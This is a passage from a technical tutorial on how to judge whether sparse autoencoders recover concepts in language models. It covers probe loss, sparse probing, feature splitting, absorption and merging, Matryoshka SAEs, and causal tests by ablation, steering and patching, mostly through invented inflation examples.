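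A's advantage comes from the balance of the test set. If only 1 text in 1,000 were about inflation, and the latents fired at the same rates on positives and negatives as before, the chance-level loss would be 0.0079. A's loss would be 0.0071, and B's would be lower, at 0.0064. The F1 ranking also reversed when the concept became rare.

The choice of negatives matters at least as much. All of A's false positives were texts about the price of one product or about other economic news. Replacing those 200 negatives with recipes, on which A presumably never fires, would reduce its loss from 0.49 to 0.17. The SAE would then appear to have recovered inflation much better, although A would be no closer to the definition. Since the metric keeps only the lowest loss, someone would notice the problem only by looking up the latent that achieved it and reading the texts on which that latent fires.

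### A latent can win without firing

In the equation, $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation value, which is its score before the SAE applies the sparsity rule. In a TopK SAE, every latent has a pre-activation value, whether or not it is among the $k$ that the SAE keeps.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the 32 largest latents per token. One latent has a pre-activation value of 2 on French text and 1 on all other text, but at least 32 other latents always have values above 3. The first latent therefore never fires, so it contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and researchers would find no texts on which it fired. Yet a probe on its pre-activation value can separate French from other text perfectly, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the SAE gets full credit for French.

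This differs from the inflation test, which counted only whether a latent fired. Pre-activation values keep information about a latent that narrowly failed to fire. But a good score then shows that the encoder has a suitable template, which is a weaker result than having a latent that fires on the concept.

A little algebra makes the point more exact. Before the sparsity rule, latent $i$ has the value $z_i = e_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}})$, where $e_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix. If the probe reads this value at a single token, its input to $\sigma$ is

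$$wz_i + b = (we_i)\cdot x + (b - we_i\cdot b_{\text{pre}})$$

which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant. In other words, the one-latent probe is a dense probe whose weights have to be a multiple of one encoder row. The metric tests whether any of the $n$ rows happens to point in a good direction for a dense probe.

A dense probe fitted to the same examples can therefore never have a higher loss than the best one-latent probe. The probe never applies the TopK rule, so the choice of $k$ affects the score only by changing which encoder rows the SAE learns. Adding rows to an existing encoder can lower the minimum loss but never raise it, even if the new rows are meaningless.

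### The 61 tasks

Gao and colleagues assembled their tasks largely from existing datasets. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Group | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "credit card", "blood pressure", "prime factors" |
| Languages | 9 | French, Greek, Swedish |
| Question answering and common sense | 9 | science questions, everyday physics, social situations |
| Facts about people | 8 | is a politician, is an athlete, is alive |
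| News topics | 4 | world, sports, business, science and technology |
| Ethics | 4 | justice, virtue, utilitarianism, deontology |
| Other | 6 | sentiment of product reviews, toxic comments, grammatical sentences |

Inflation is not among them, and the nearest task is business news.

The language tasks are the most likely to correspond to single features. The language of a passage affects almost every next word, so tracking it helps a model's predictions, and the Arabic-script latent shows that an SAE can isolate something similar. The sentiment of a review is also a reasonable guess, since it affects much of what the reviewer is likely to write next.

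The phrase tasks are plausible for another reason. A model that reads "credit" and then "card" has to combine the two words to predict what follows, and a latent could represent the combination. But such a latent is very narrow, and an SAE could have one for each of the 21 phrases and still lack latents for broader concepts such as debt or illness. The phrases make up about a third of the tasks, so they contribute about a third of the average.

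News topics are convenient categories for sorting articles. Business news includes mergers, unemployment and inflation, and a model could represent each of these without having a single variable for business. The tasks about people depend on what the model has learned. If GPT-2 small has never learned that a certain person is a politician, no SAE can find that fact in its activations.

The question-answering tasks have the same difficulty and a further one. A yes-or-no version of such a task presumably involves deciding whether a candidate answer to a question is right. The hypothesised feature would then be something like "this answer is correct", and it's far from obvious that a model represents correctness in the same way for science questions as for social situations. The ethics tasks require a similar assumption, because a model could judge a situation using many considerations without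 having one variable for the verdict.

One of the remaining tasks, Word-in-Context, is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It would be odd to expect one latent to capture this, because it is a relation between two uses of a word. Another task is to decide whether a text is in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Base64 looks so unlike ordinary prose that a failure to detect it would be surprising.

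Failing on French is therefore a much worse sign for an SAE than failing on Word-in-Context, but the average weights the two failures equally.

### The results from 2024

Most of the results are for SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Gao and colleagues show the losses mainly in plots, so the trends are easier to read than the exact values.

Probe loss generally improved as the number of latents grew. This fits the hope that a larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but a larger dictionary also gives the search more latents to choose from.

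Raising L0, the number of active latents per token, improved probe loss at first and then made it worse, clearly so at $k = 512$. Gao and colleagues connect this to a change in what the SAE learns. GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so when $k$ approaches that number the SAE can do well by learning the few hundred directions along which activations vary most and using them on nearly every token. They found many such dense latents at $k = 512$ and the first signs of them at around 256. Before that point, raising L0 improved probe loss but made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens, so the best L0 depends on which metric a researcher cares about.

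Depth in the model involved a similar trade-off. With $n = 32{,}768$ and $k = 32$, SAEs on later layers had better probe losses, while latents from earlier layers were easier to explain. The better probe losses seem natural, because deciding whether an article is about business means combining information from many words, and a model has had more opportunity to do so by its later layers. The trend may not extend to the last layer. Gao and colleagues found qualitatively worse results there in early experiments and settled on layer 8.

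TopK SAEs generally had lower probe losses than ReLU SAEs at the same L0. Both had substantially lower losses than the channels of the residual stream, which are the individual numbers in the activation. A channel, like a latent, gives a probe a single value to read, so this comparison shows that some latents match the labelled concepts better than any channel does.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that probe loss improved throughout the training of SAEs with about 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. The largest SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens, and latents that matched the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion. This is perhaps the most encouraging of the 2024 results, because training the SAEs to reconstruct activations also improved probe loss, which they were not trained to reduce.

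The channels of GPT-4's residual stream had an average loss of 0.600, and the SAEs did better. If all 61 datasets were balanced, 0.600 would not be far below the chance level of 0.693. A probe would score 0.600 if it typically gave the correct label a probability of 55%. But an average of about 0.60 could come from a slight success on every task, or from solving 8 of the 61 tasks perfectly and staying at chance on the other 53. An SAE's average is ambiguous in the same way, and only the losses for separate tasks can show how many concepts it recovered.

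Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and wanted more tasks of higher quality. With 61 balanced tasks, improving from chance to perfect on one task changes the average by only 0.011, so a small difference between two SAEs could be due to one or two datasets. They also used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, which is shorter than many product reviews, and suspected that this was too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

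### Probes that read several latents

Probe loss uses only one latent per concept. In k-sparse probing, a more general method, the probe can use a small number $k$ of units. This $k$ is unrelated to the $k$ in a TopK SAE, which is the number of latents the SAE keeps active.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues used the method in 2023 on the neurons of Pythia, a family of open language models, before anyone applied it to SAEs. According to *Evaluating SAEs*, a summary of such methods, they found that some middle-layer neurons each encoded a single concept, while the early layers seemed to rely more on superposition. Gao and colleagues describe their metric as a similar approach that always uses $k = 1$ and replaces neurons with latents. They also took their phrase tasks and their tasks about people from Gurnee and colleagues.

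SAEBench includes a version of k-sparse probing. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues compare every latent's mean activation on the positive examples with its mean on the negative ones. They use this comparison to select the $k$ most relevant latents, then train one linear probe on them together. The score is the probe's accuracy. They use $k = 1$, 2 and 5 but concentrate on $k = 1$, because a person trying to understand a model would like one latent per concept. They include the larger values in case a concept is spread over several latents.

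This procedure takes less compute than the search by Gao and colleagues because it fits one probe per concept instead of one per latent. A latent that never fires also can't be the best match, since its mean activation is zero on both classes. But ranking latents by the difference in means can select the wrong one. Suppose one latent has the value 100 on 5% of the positives and zero everywhere else, while another has the value 2 on every positive and zero on every negative. The means differ by 5 for the first latent and by 2 for the second, so a plain ranking by difference would select the first, which gives 52.5% accuracy on balanced data. Fitting a probe to every latent would have found the second, which gives 100%.

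A second weakness appears when $k$ is larger than 1. Suppose the SAE in the inflation example has a latent C, which fires on 240 of the 250 positives that lack the word "inflation" and on 10 negatives, none of which B fires on. B and C divide the concept between them, and a probe that answers yes when either fires is right on 928 of the 1,000 texts, compared with 800 for A alone. However, if every firing has the value 1, the difference in means is 0.60 for A, 0.46 for C and 0.40 for B. Ranking latents one at a time therefore selects A and C instead of B and C. Because A and C fire on many of the same texts, no probe on that pair can be right on more than 850.

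SAEBench's sparse probing covers 35 binary tasks, including language identification, professions and sentiment, according to *Evaluating SAEs*. The tasks overlap with the more natural part of the list by Gao and colleagues but leave out the 21 phrases. Karvonen and colleagues applied the test to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to work by themselves, scored at or near the top on sparse probing at commonly used values of L0, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues often had trouble distinguishing several other designs on SAEBench's metrics.

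Kantamneni and Engels (2025) assembled a larger collection of 113 binary datasets. This answers the request for a broader range of tasks, but they had a different purpose. As *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains, they reasoned that if SAEs extract meaningful features, probes on latents should beat ordinary dense probes where good dense probes are hard to learn. They therefore tested settings such as scarce data, rare positives and wrong labels. On average over the datasets, the latent-based probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every setting.

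That result concerns whether SAEs help people build classifiers. An SAE could do worse than a dense probe at detecting French and still recover the French feature, in the sense of having one latent that tracks French well.

### Why a dense probe cannot locate a concept

A probe with more inputs would be more accurate than one restricted to one latent, or to five, but less informative about an SAE. A dense probe on the raw activations gives the same result whichever SAE researchers train, so it cannot be used to evaluate one. A probe that reads all the latents at once does depend on the SAE, but it can miss the difference between a concept that sits in one latent and a concept spread over many.

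An argument by Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, shows why, and two dimensions are enough to illustrate it. Suppose latent 1 has the value 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, while latent 2 has the value 1 on text about football and 0 otherwise. Call their values $z_1$ and $z_2$. Now rotate the two axes by 45° to get a new pair of latents with the values

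$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Text | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor football | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French, not football | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Football, not French | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| French and football | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Let the four kinds of text be equally common. Before the rotation, a probe on latent 1 detects French perfectly. After it, no single latent does. When $u$ is 0.71, the text is as likely to be French as not, and half of all texts are in that position. The best probe on $u$ has a loss of about 0.35 and an accuracy of 75%, and $v$ does no better. A probe that reads both new latents can still compute

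$$\frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}} = z_1$$

and detect French perfectly, just as a probe on both of the old latents could.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $QQ^\top$ is the identity. Replace the latents $z$ by $Q^\top z$ and the decoder $W$ by $WQ$. The reconstruction is then $WQQ^\top z = Wz$, exactly as before. A probe that used the weights $a$ can switch to $Q^\top a$, and its output is

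$$(Q^\top a)^\top(Q^\top z) = a^\top QQ^\top z = a^\top z$$

so every prediction stays the same. Neither reconstruction error nor a probe on all the latents can tell the clean pair from the mixed one. A probe restricted to one latent can.

Gupte and colleagues worked with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity rule, whereas real SAEs have some protection against such rotations. In the example, the average number of nonzero latents rises from 1 to 1.25, and some values of $v$ are negative, which ReLU would turn into zero. Training for sparsity would therefore tend to favour the clean pair. The argument shows only that a dense probe would not detect mixed concepts in an SAE, not that SAEs do mix them.

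Gupte and colleagues also found that the two kinds of probe gave different results in practice. They trained Pythia-160M for five rounds, each on text that the previous round's model had written, and trained a second copy on human text for comparison. After each round, they adjusted the original SAE to the changed model. This largely restored its reconstruction, and the performance of probes that read every latent recovered too. Probes that read only the top few latents still performed worse than in the comparison model. The information was still in the latents, but it had become less concentrated in individual ones. The results for Gemma 2 2B were more mixed, varying between layers and metrics.

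## How an expected concept goes missing, splits or merges

A high probe loss for inflation shows that no single latent tracks the concept well, but it doesn't show why. The SAE may have no latent for inflation, or it may have split the concept among several latents. It may have a latent that doesn't activate on some kinds of inflation text, or one that also activates on something else. These faults produce different patterns of errors. The inflation examples below are invented, and each uses 500 positives and 500 negatives, as the earlier test did.

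### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for London boroughs among the 34 million latents of an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. They found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even though the model could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many.

They used a human rater's judgement rather than probe loss to decide what counted as a match. To look for Richard Feynman, for example, they gave the model the text "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each one fires on. The rater accepted a latent if its explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" failed, while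 "especially Richard Feynman" just passed.

This procedure needs no labelled texts, so it can be used for hundreds of concepts. But it includes no negative examples, and it relies on explanations written by a language model, which can be wrong about what a latent does. A latent that fires on only a tenth of all mentions of Camden could pass. The 60% is therefore the share of boroughs with a plausible candidate latent, and a test that measured precision and recall might well give a lower figure.

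Templeton and colleagues tested what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appears in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appear often in this text almost always had a latent, and those that rarely appear did not. The same pattern held for the other categories and for all three SAEs, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

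A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. About 2% of the smallest SAE's latents were dead, 35% of the middle one's and 65% of the largest one's, so the thresholds were near 1 token in 1 million, 1 in 2.7 million and 1 in 12 million. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its threshold was only about 11 times lower because most of the additional latents were dead. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues would expect to need around a billion live latents.

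It is unclear whether a concept goes missing because it is rare in the SAE's training data or because it is rare in the model's. The SAEs learned from a mixture of text much like the one used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Training the SAE on more economics articles would help it recover economic concepts if the cause is rarity in the SAE's data, but might not if the cause is rarity in the model's.

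Bracket creep is more likely to be missing from a dictionary of this size than inflation in general, which is much too common to be left out. Bracket creep happens when inflation pushes people's pay into higher tax bands even though the pay buys no more than before. If it comes up once in 50 million tokens, even the largest of the three SAEs would probably lack a latent for it, and the best match might be a latent for taxes. If half of the negatives are about other tax news, that latent would fire on all 500 positives and 250 negatives, giving it perfect recall but a precision of only 0.67.

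The SAE can still carry the information when no single latent matches the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Similarly, if the other 250 negatives are about inflation but not tax, a probe that reads a tax latent and an inflation latent can detect bracket creep perfectly, since only the positives activate both. If a dense probe detects the concept well but no single latent does, the activations contain the concept and the dictionary lacks a unit for it. If the dense probe fails too, a larger dictionary is unlikely to help.

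### One concept among several latents

Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it can make a concept harder to find as the dictionary grows.

Suppose 250 of the inflation positives are about consumer prices, 100 about hyperinflation and 150 about central banks trying to bring inflation down. A small SAE has one latent that fires on all of them. A larger one has a separate latent for each group, and none of the three fires on a negative. Together the three latents still fire on every positive, but the best single latent fires on only half of them.

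| | Bracket creep (no latent) | Inflation (three latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the best latent | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Recall of the best latent | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Loss of the best one-latent probe | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| F1 with one latent | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| F1 with two latents | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| F1 with three latents | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision and recall distinguish a missing concept from a split one. When a concept is split, each latent is precise but covers only part of the concept, so a probe combines them by predicting the concept when any of them fires. When a concept is missing, the latents that stand in for it are too broad, so the probe has to require that they fire together. Probe loss does not distinguish the two cases because it is identical in both, and adding latents to the probe doesn't either, because it helps in both.

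In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether larger SAEs add concepts or only divide the old ones more finely. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. An added latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction supplied information it had lacked, while one that made reconstruction worse duplicated something it already represented.

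They found that cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, predicted the outcome fairly well. Latents whose direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE tended to help. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's. So a larger dictionary both fills gaps and replaces existing latents with different ones.

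Sometimes the latents that replace a concept's latent each represent a combination of concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can cover these with six latents, but then needs two active latents for every coloured shape. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active at a time. Sparsity training favours this second arrangement, which has no latent for blue. An SAE could likewise have separate latents for inflation in Britain, inflation in Turkey and other countries, but none for inflation in general. If the positives were divided equally among 20 countries, the best latent would have a recall of 5%.

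Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the latents are not purely combinations of its units.

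These results count against researchers' hope that a big enough SAE would find canonical units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Between two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close counterpart, so the list of latents depends much more on the size researchers choose than on chance differences between training runs.

Leask and colleagues also ran a one-latent probing test across their dictionary sizes, using eight datasets that included the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text. Accuracy should rise with size if larger dictionaries mainly fill gaps, and fall if they mainly split concepts. They found that the relationship was "complex and dataset dependent". Gao and colleagues had found that probe loss generally improved with size, but they averaged over 61 tasks, and an average can improve while results for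 particular concepts get worse. A researcher who wants one concept therefore has reason to try several dictionary sizes, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

### Absorption into a narrower latent

A latent can also match a concept closely and still fail to fire on a few clear examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a latent in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. It fires on words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

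The narrow latent for "short" has absorbed the general feature "begins with S", which the missing latent would normally represent. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a dense probe uses to detect an initial S. That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "begins with S" to the activation. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first removed only the latent's component along the probe's direction, switching it off had little effect.

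Training for sparsity rewards this. Suppose the model represents inflation by a direction $f_1$ and the German hyperinflation of 1923 by a direction $f_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Text about 1923 is always about inflation as well, so its activation is $f_1 + f_2$, while other inflation text has the activation $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with two latents and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

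| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (inflation) | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2 (1923) | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On text about 1923, latent 1 has the value $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The ReLU design's penalty depends on the sum of the latents' values, which is $2 - \delta$. With no absorption the sum is 2, and with full absorption it is 1, so training pushes $\delta$ towards 1. Here the decoder direction of latent 2 gets longer as $\delta$ grows. If training holds all decoder directions at length 1, latent 2 needs a value of 1.41 under full absorption, which is still less than 2.

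A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it, because using one latent to represent two features lets another latent be active. Chanin and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of SAE show absorption in small experiments with synthetic data. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When they changed the data so that a specific feature appeared only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

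When the strength of the general feature varied, absorption was sometimes only partial. The general latent still activated, with a value of 0.22, when both features were at full strength, but it did not activate when the general feature was at 0.75.

Reading latents before the sparsity rule, as Gao and colleagues did for probe loss, does not solve the problem. Under full absorption, latent 1 scores $(f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 0$ on text about 1923, the same as on text that does not involve inflation, so no threshold on latent 1 can separate the two.

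Now suppose 12 narrow latents, for 1923 and 11 other episodes, each absorb 10 of the 500 inflation positives. The main latent fires on the other 380 and on no negatives, which gives a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.86. Adding the latent for 1923 to the probe raises F1 by only 0.013. Absorption therefore shows up as a precise latent whose misses cluster in particular subjects and whose F1 barely improves with each latent added. A test set without those 12 episodes would not reveal the absorption, because the main latent would have an F1 of 1.

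### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption with first letters because anyone can check the right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a word whose letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at that last word and trained a dense probe for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they then looked for absorption as follows:

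1. Train probes on 1, 2, 3 and more latents, and keep adding latents while each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. The latents kept at this stage are the parts of an ordinary split.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the dense probe is right.
3. For each such word, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
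4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other, and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the dense probe classifies correctly. The first step keeps harmless splits out of the count. In one SAE, for instance, the letter L was split between an upper-case latent and a lower-case latent. Using two latents instead of one raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results.

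Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones. The rates appear only in plots, which show more absorption in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0. Absorption also occurred in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The true rates are probably higher, because the procedure misses words where two latents share the absorbed feature and words where the main latent still fires weakly. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

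First letters are an unusual concept because each letter covers thousands of specific words, so the absorption rate for economic concepts could be quite different. But training an SAE to be sparse favours absorption whenever one concept implies another.

*Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the task and treats a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent with no false positives could pass this threshold while missing almost three-quarters of the words, so whether a letter counts as represented is weak evidence about absorption.

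### Concepts merged by the wrong L0

Absorption and splitting make latents too narrow, but training can also blend different concepts into one latent if L0 is too low. Suppose that text about inflation often mentions interest rates, that the two concepts have directions at right angles, and that an SAE can use only one active latent for both. If the latent points along the inflation direction, the squared error is 0 on text about inflation alone and 1 on text about both. Tilting the latent 10° towards interest rates raises the error on inflation alone to 0.03 but reduces the error on text about both to 0.66. If the two concepts often appear together, the tilted latent gives a lower average error, although it represents a mixture of the two.

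Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed the effect on synthetic data. In one experiment five features were each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and one of the five was correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started an SAE from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the correlated feature. When they made the correlations negative, those four latents took on a negative amount of it.

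A larger experiment, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, compared an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88. Anyone choosing between them by the usual method, reconstruction at equal sparsity, would have rejected the correct SAE. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, whereas setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully correct them.

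Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the value at which probes on a few latents work best. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0, and tested them on Kantamneni and Engels's collection of more than 100 tasks. The probes performed best at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, so by this evidence they are too sparse. The difference is modest, however, since F1 varied by less than 0.1 over the whole range of L0 in the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16 latents per probe.

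The best L0 also varies by concept. In the first-letter task, the cleanest latents of Gemma 2 2B came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own firing threshold, performed better at high L0 than SAEs with one threshold for all latents.

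They also propose a check that needs no labels. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions overlap more. The average overlap between pairs of latents should therefore be lowest near the right L0, and on synthetic data it was. On Gemma 2 2B, the average overlap sometimes barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, so the check is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

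A merged latent could pass the original inflation test because the test excluded texts that are only about interest rates. Suppose a latent that mixes inflation with interest rates fires on 480 positives and 10 negatives, for a precision of 0.98. If it also fired on 80 of 100 added negatives about interest rates alone, its precision would fall to 0.84. Borderline texts may not belong in the main score, but researchers should still test the latent on them and report how often it fires. The typical sign of merging is a cluster of false positives in a subject that often accompanies the concept.

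### What Matryoshka SAEs change

The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption. Suppose the latent for inflation is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for 1923 is only in the larger ones. If the inflation latent didn't fire on text about 1923, the full dictionary could still represent inflation through the 1923 latent, but the smallest dictionary could not, and the loss would rise.

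*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test of feature absorption on synthetic data with one general feature and several specific ones that appear only alongside it. An ordinary SAE with the correct number of latents absorbed the general feature, while a Matryoshka SAE with the same number kept it active.

The results are less clear-cut in language models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, on SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B showed substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs, and had fewer latents that combine several concepts. Scores on tasks such as sparse probing also held steady or improved as dictionaries grew, which suggests that concepts could still be found in the larger ones. But the nested training needs more computation, and it does not guarantee that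 the same latents will reappear in another training run or at another L0. It also adds no latents, so a concept as rare as bracket creep would probably still be missing.

### Whether a group of latents counts as recovery

The SAE with separate latents for consumer prices, hyperinflation and central banks scores poorly for inflation on a one-latent test, although its three latents together cover the whole concept and each is easy to understand. It differs from the SAE that passes only in having narrower latents, and how narrow they are depends largely on the dictionary size the researchers chose. The narrower latents may even be more useful. Chanin and colleagues similarly note that one latent for the letter L and a pair for its upper and lower case are both reasonable, depending on the purpose. A metric that counts only single latents penalises an SAE for making distinctions that the researchers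 did not name.

The argument against counting groups of latents is that a large enough group can detect almost anything. A probe on all the latents is close to a dense probe, which does not show where a concept is. Even if groups are limited to pairs, an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million of them, and some will fit a small test set by chance. The tax and inflation latents together detect bracket creep perfectly, but a person reading the dictionary would not find a latent for bracket creep.

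A reasonable rule is to count a group of latents as recovering a concept if the group is small, researchers fixed its maximum size beforehand, and each latent is precise on its own. The three inflation latents pass, since each fires only on inflation and together they cover it. The pair for bracket creep fails because each latent fires on many unrelated texts. Researchers should also choose the group on one set of texts, score it on another, and report the score for a single latent as well, so that readers can see how much the result depends on grouping.

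Absorption is the hardest case for this rule. The main inflation latent and the 12 narrow ones are precise and together cover every positive, but 13 latents is not a small group. More importantly, nobody could have listed the 12 exceptions without first finding the texts that the main latent missed. A real dictionary may have many more, in subjects the test set does not include. It is more accurate to report that the SAE partly recovered inflation, with a recall of 0.76, and to list the known gaps.

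## Testing whether a recovered feature has the expected effect

Probe loss and F1 measure how well a latent's value correlates with a concept in labelled text, but a latent can predict inflation perfectly without affecting the language model's output. To test whether the model uses what the latent represents, researchers have to change the latent's value and check whether the output changes as they expect.

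### Prediction without use

Suppose an early layer detects that a text is about inflation and records this along two directions of the activation. Later layers use the first direction to predict what a central bank will do, and nothing uses the second. A latent that follows the second direction would have a perfect F1 on any set of texts, but changing it would not affect the model's answers.

Similarly, the original absorption measure for the first-letter task stops working once the model has moved information about the letter to a later token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used a probe to replace the part of the measure that depended on switching latents off. The probe doesn't require the model to use the letter at the word's own position.

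Prediction and effect can also differ because a latent's value depends on its encoder row, but its contribution to the activation lies along its decoder direction. The formula for probe loss doesn't include the decoder. Shuffling the decoder directions among an SAE's latents would therefore leave its probe loss unchanged, even if turning up the "inflation" latent then made the model write about football.

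### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers have three common ways to intervene on a latent. Let $z_i$ be the latent's value on some text, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $x$ the activation. Each intervention replaces $x$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (v - z_i)\,d_i$$

and lets the model carry on from there. They differ only in the new value $v$. Ablation removes the latent's contribution by setting $v$ to zero, or to the latent's average value. Steering sets $v$ to a value that the researcher picks, often a high one. Activation patching sets $v$ to the value the latent has on a second, deliberately different text. Bricken and colleagues used the first two on their Arabic latent.

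Take two invented texts. The first is "Prices in Norland rose by 12% last year, and its main export was fish." The second is "Prices in Norland fell by 2% last year, and its main export was timber." Suppose that the model, asked what the central bank will do to interest rates, answers "raise" after the first text and "cut" after the second. It also answers correctly about exports. If a latent represents inflation and the model uses it, the interventions should have these effects:

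| Intervention | Central bank | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the latent on the first text | "raise" becomes less likely | still "fish" |
| Steer it upwards on the second text | "cut" becomes "raise" | still "timber" |
| Patch it from the second text into the first | "raise" becomes "cut" | still "fish" |

The exports column matters as much as the other one. Copying the whole activation from the second text into the first could well produce "cut", but it would also tend to change the export from fish to timber, and the result would not be evidence about inflation in particular.

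Patching a single latent might fail here even if the latent does represent inflation. An inflation latent should be zero when prices fall, as they do in the second text, so patching in its value from that text is the same as ablating it. This removes the information that prices are rising without adding the information that they are falling, so the model might answer "hold". To get "cut", researchers may have to copy in a latent for falling prices as well.

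*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, relies on patching from a second input. One argument for patching is that the patched part of the model only takes values that it has on some text. Holding a latent at ten times its usual maximum can push the model into a state that no text produces, and the model's behaviour in that state may be little evidence of how it normally works.

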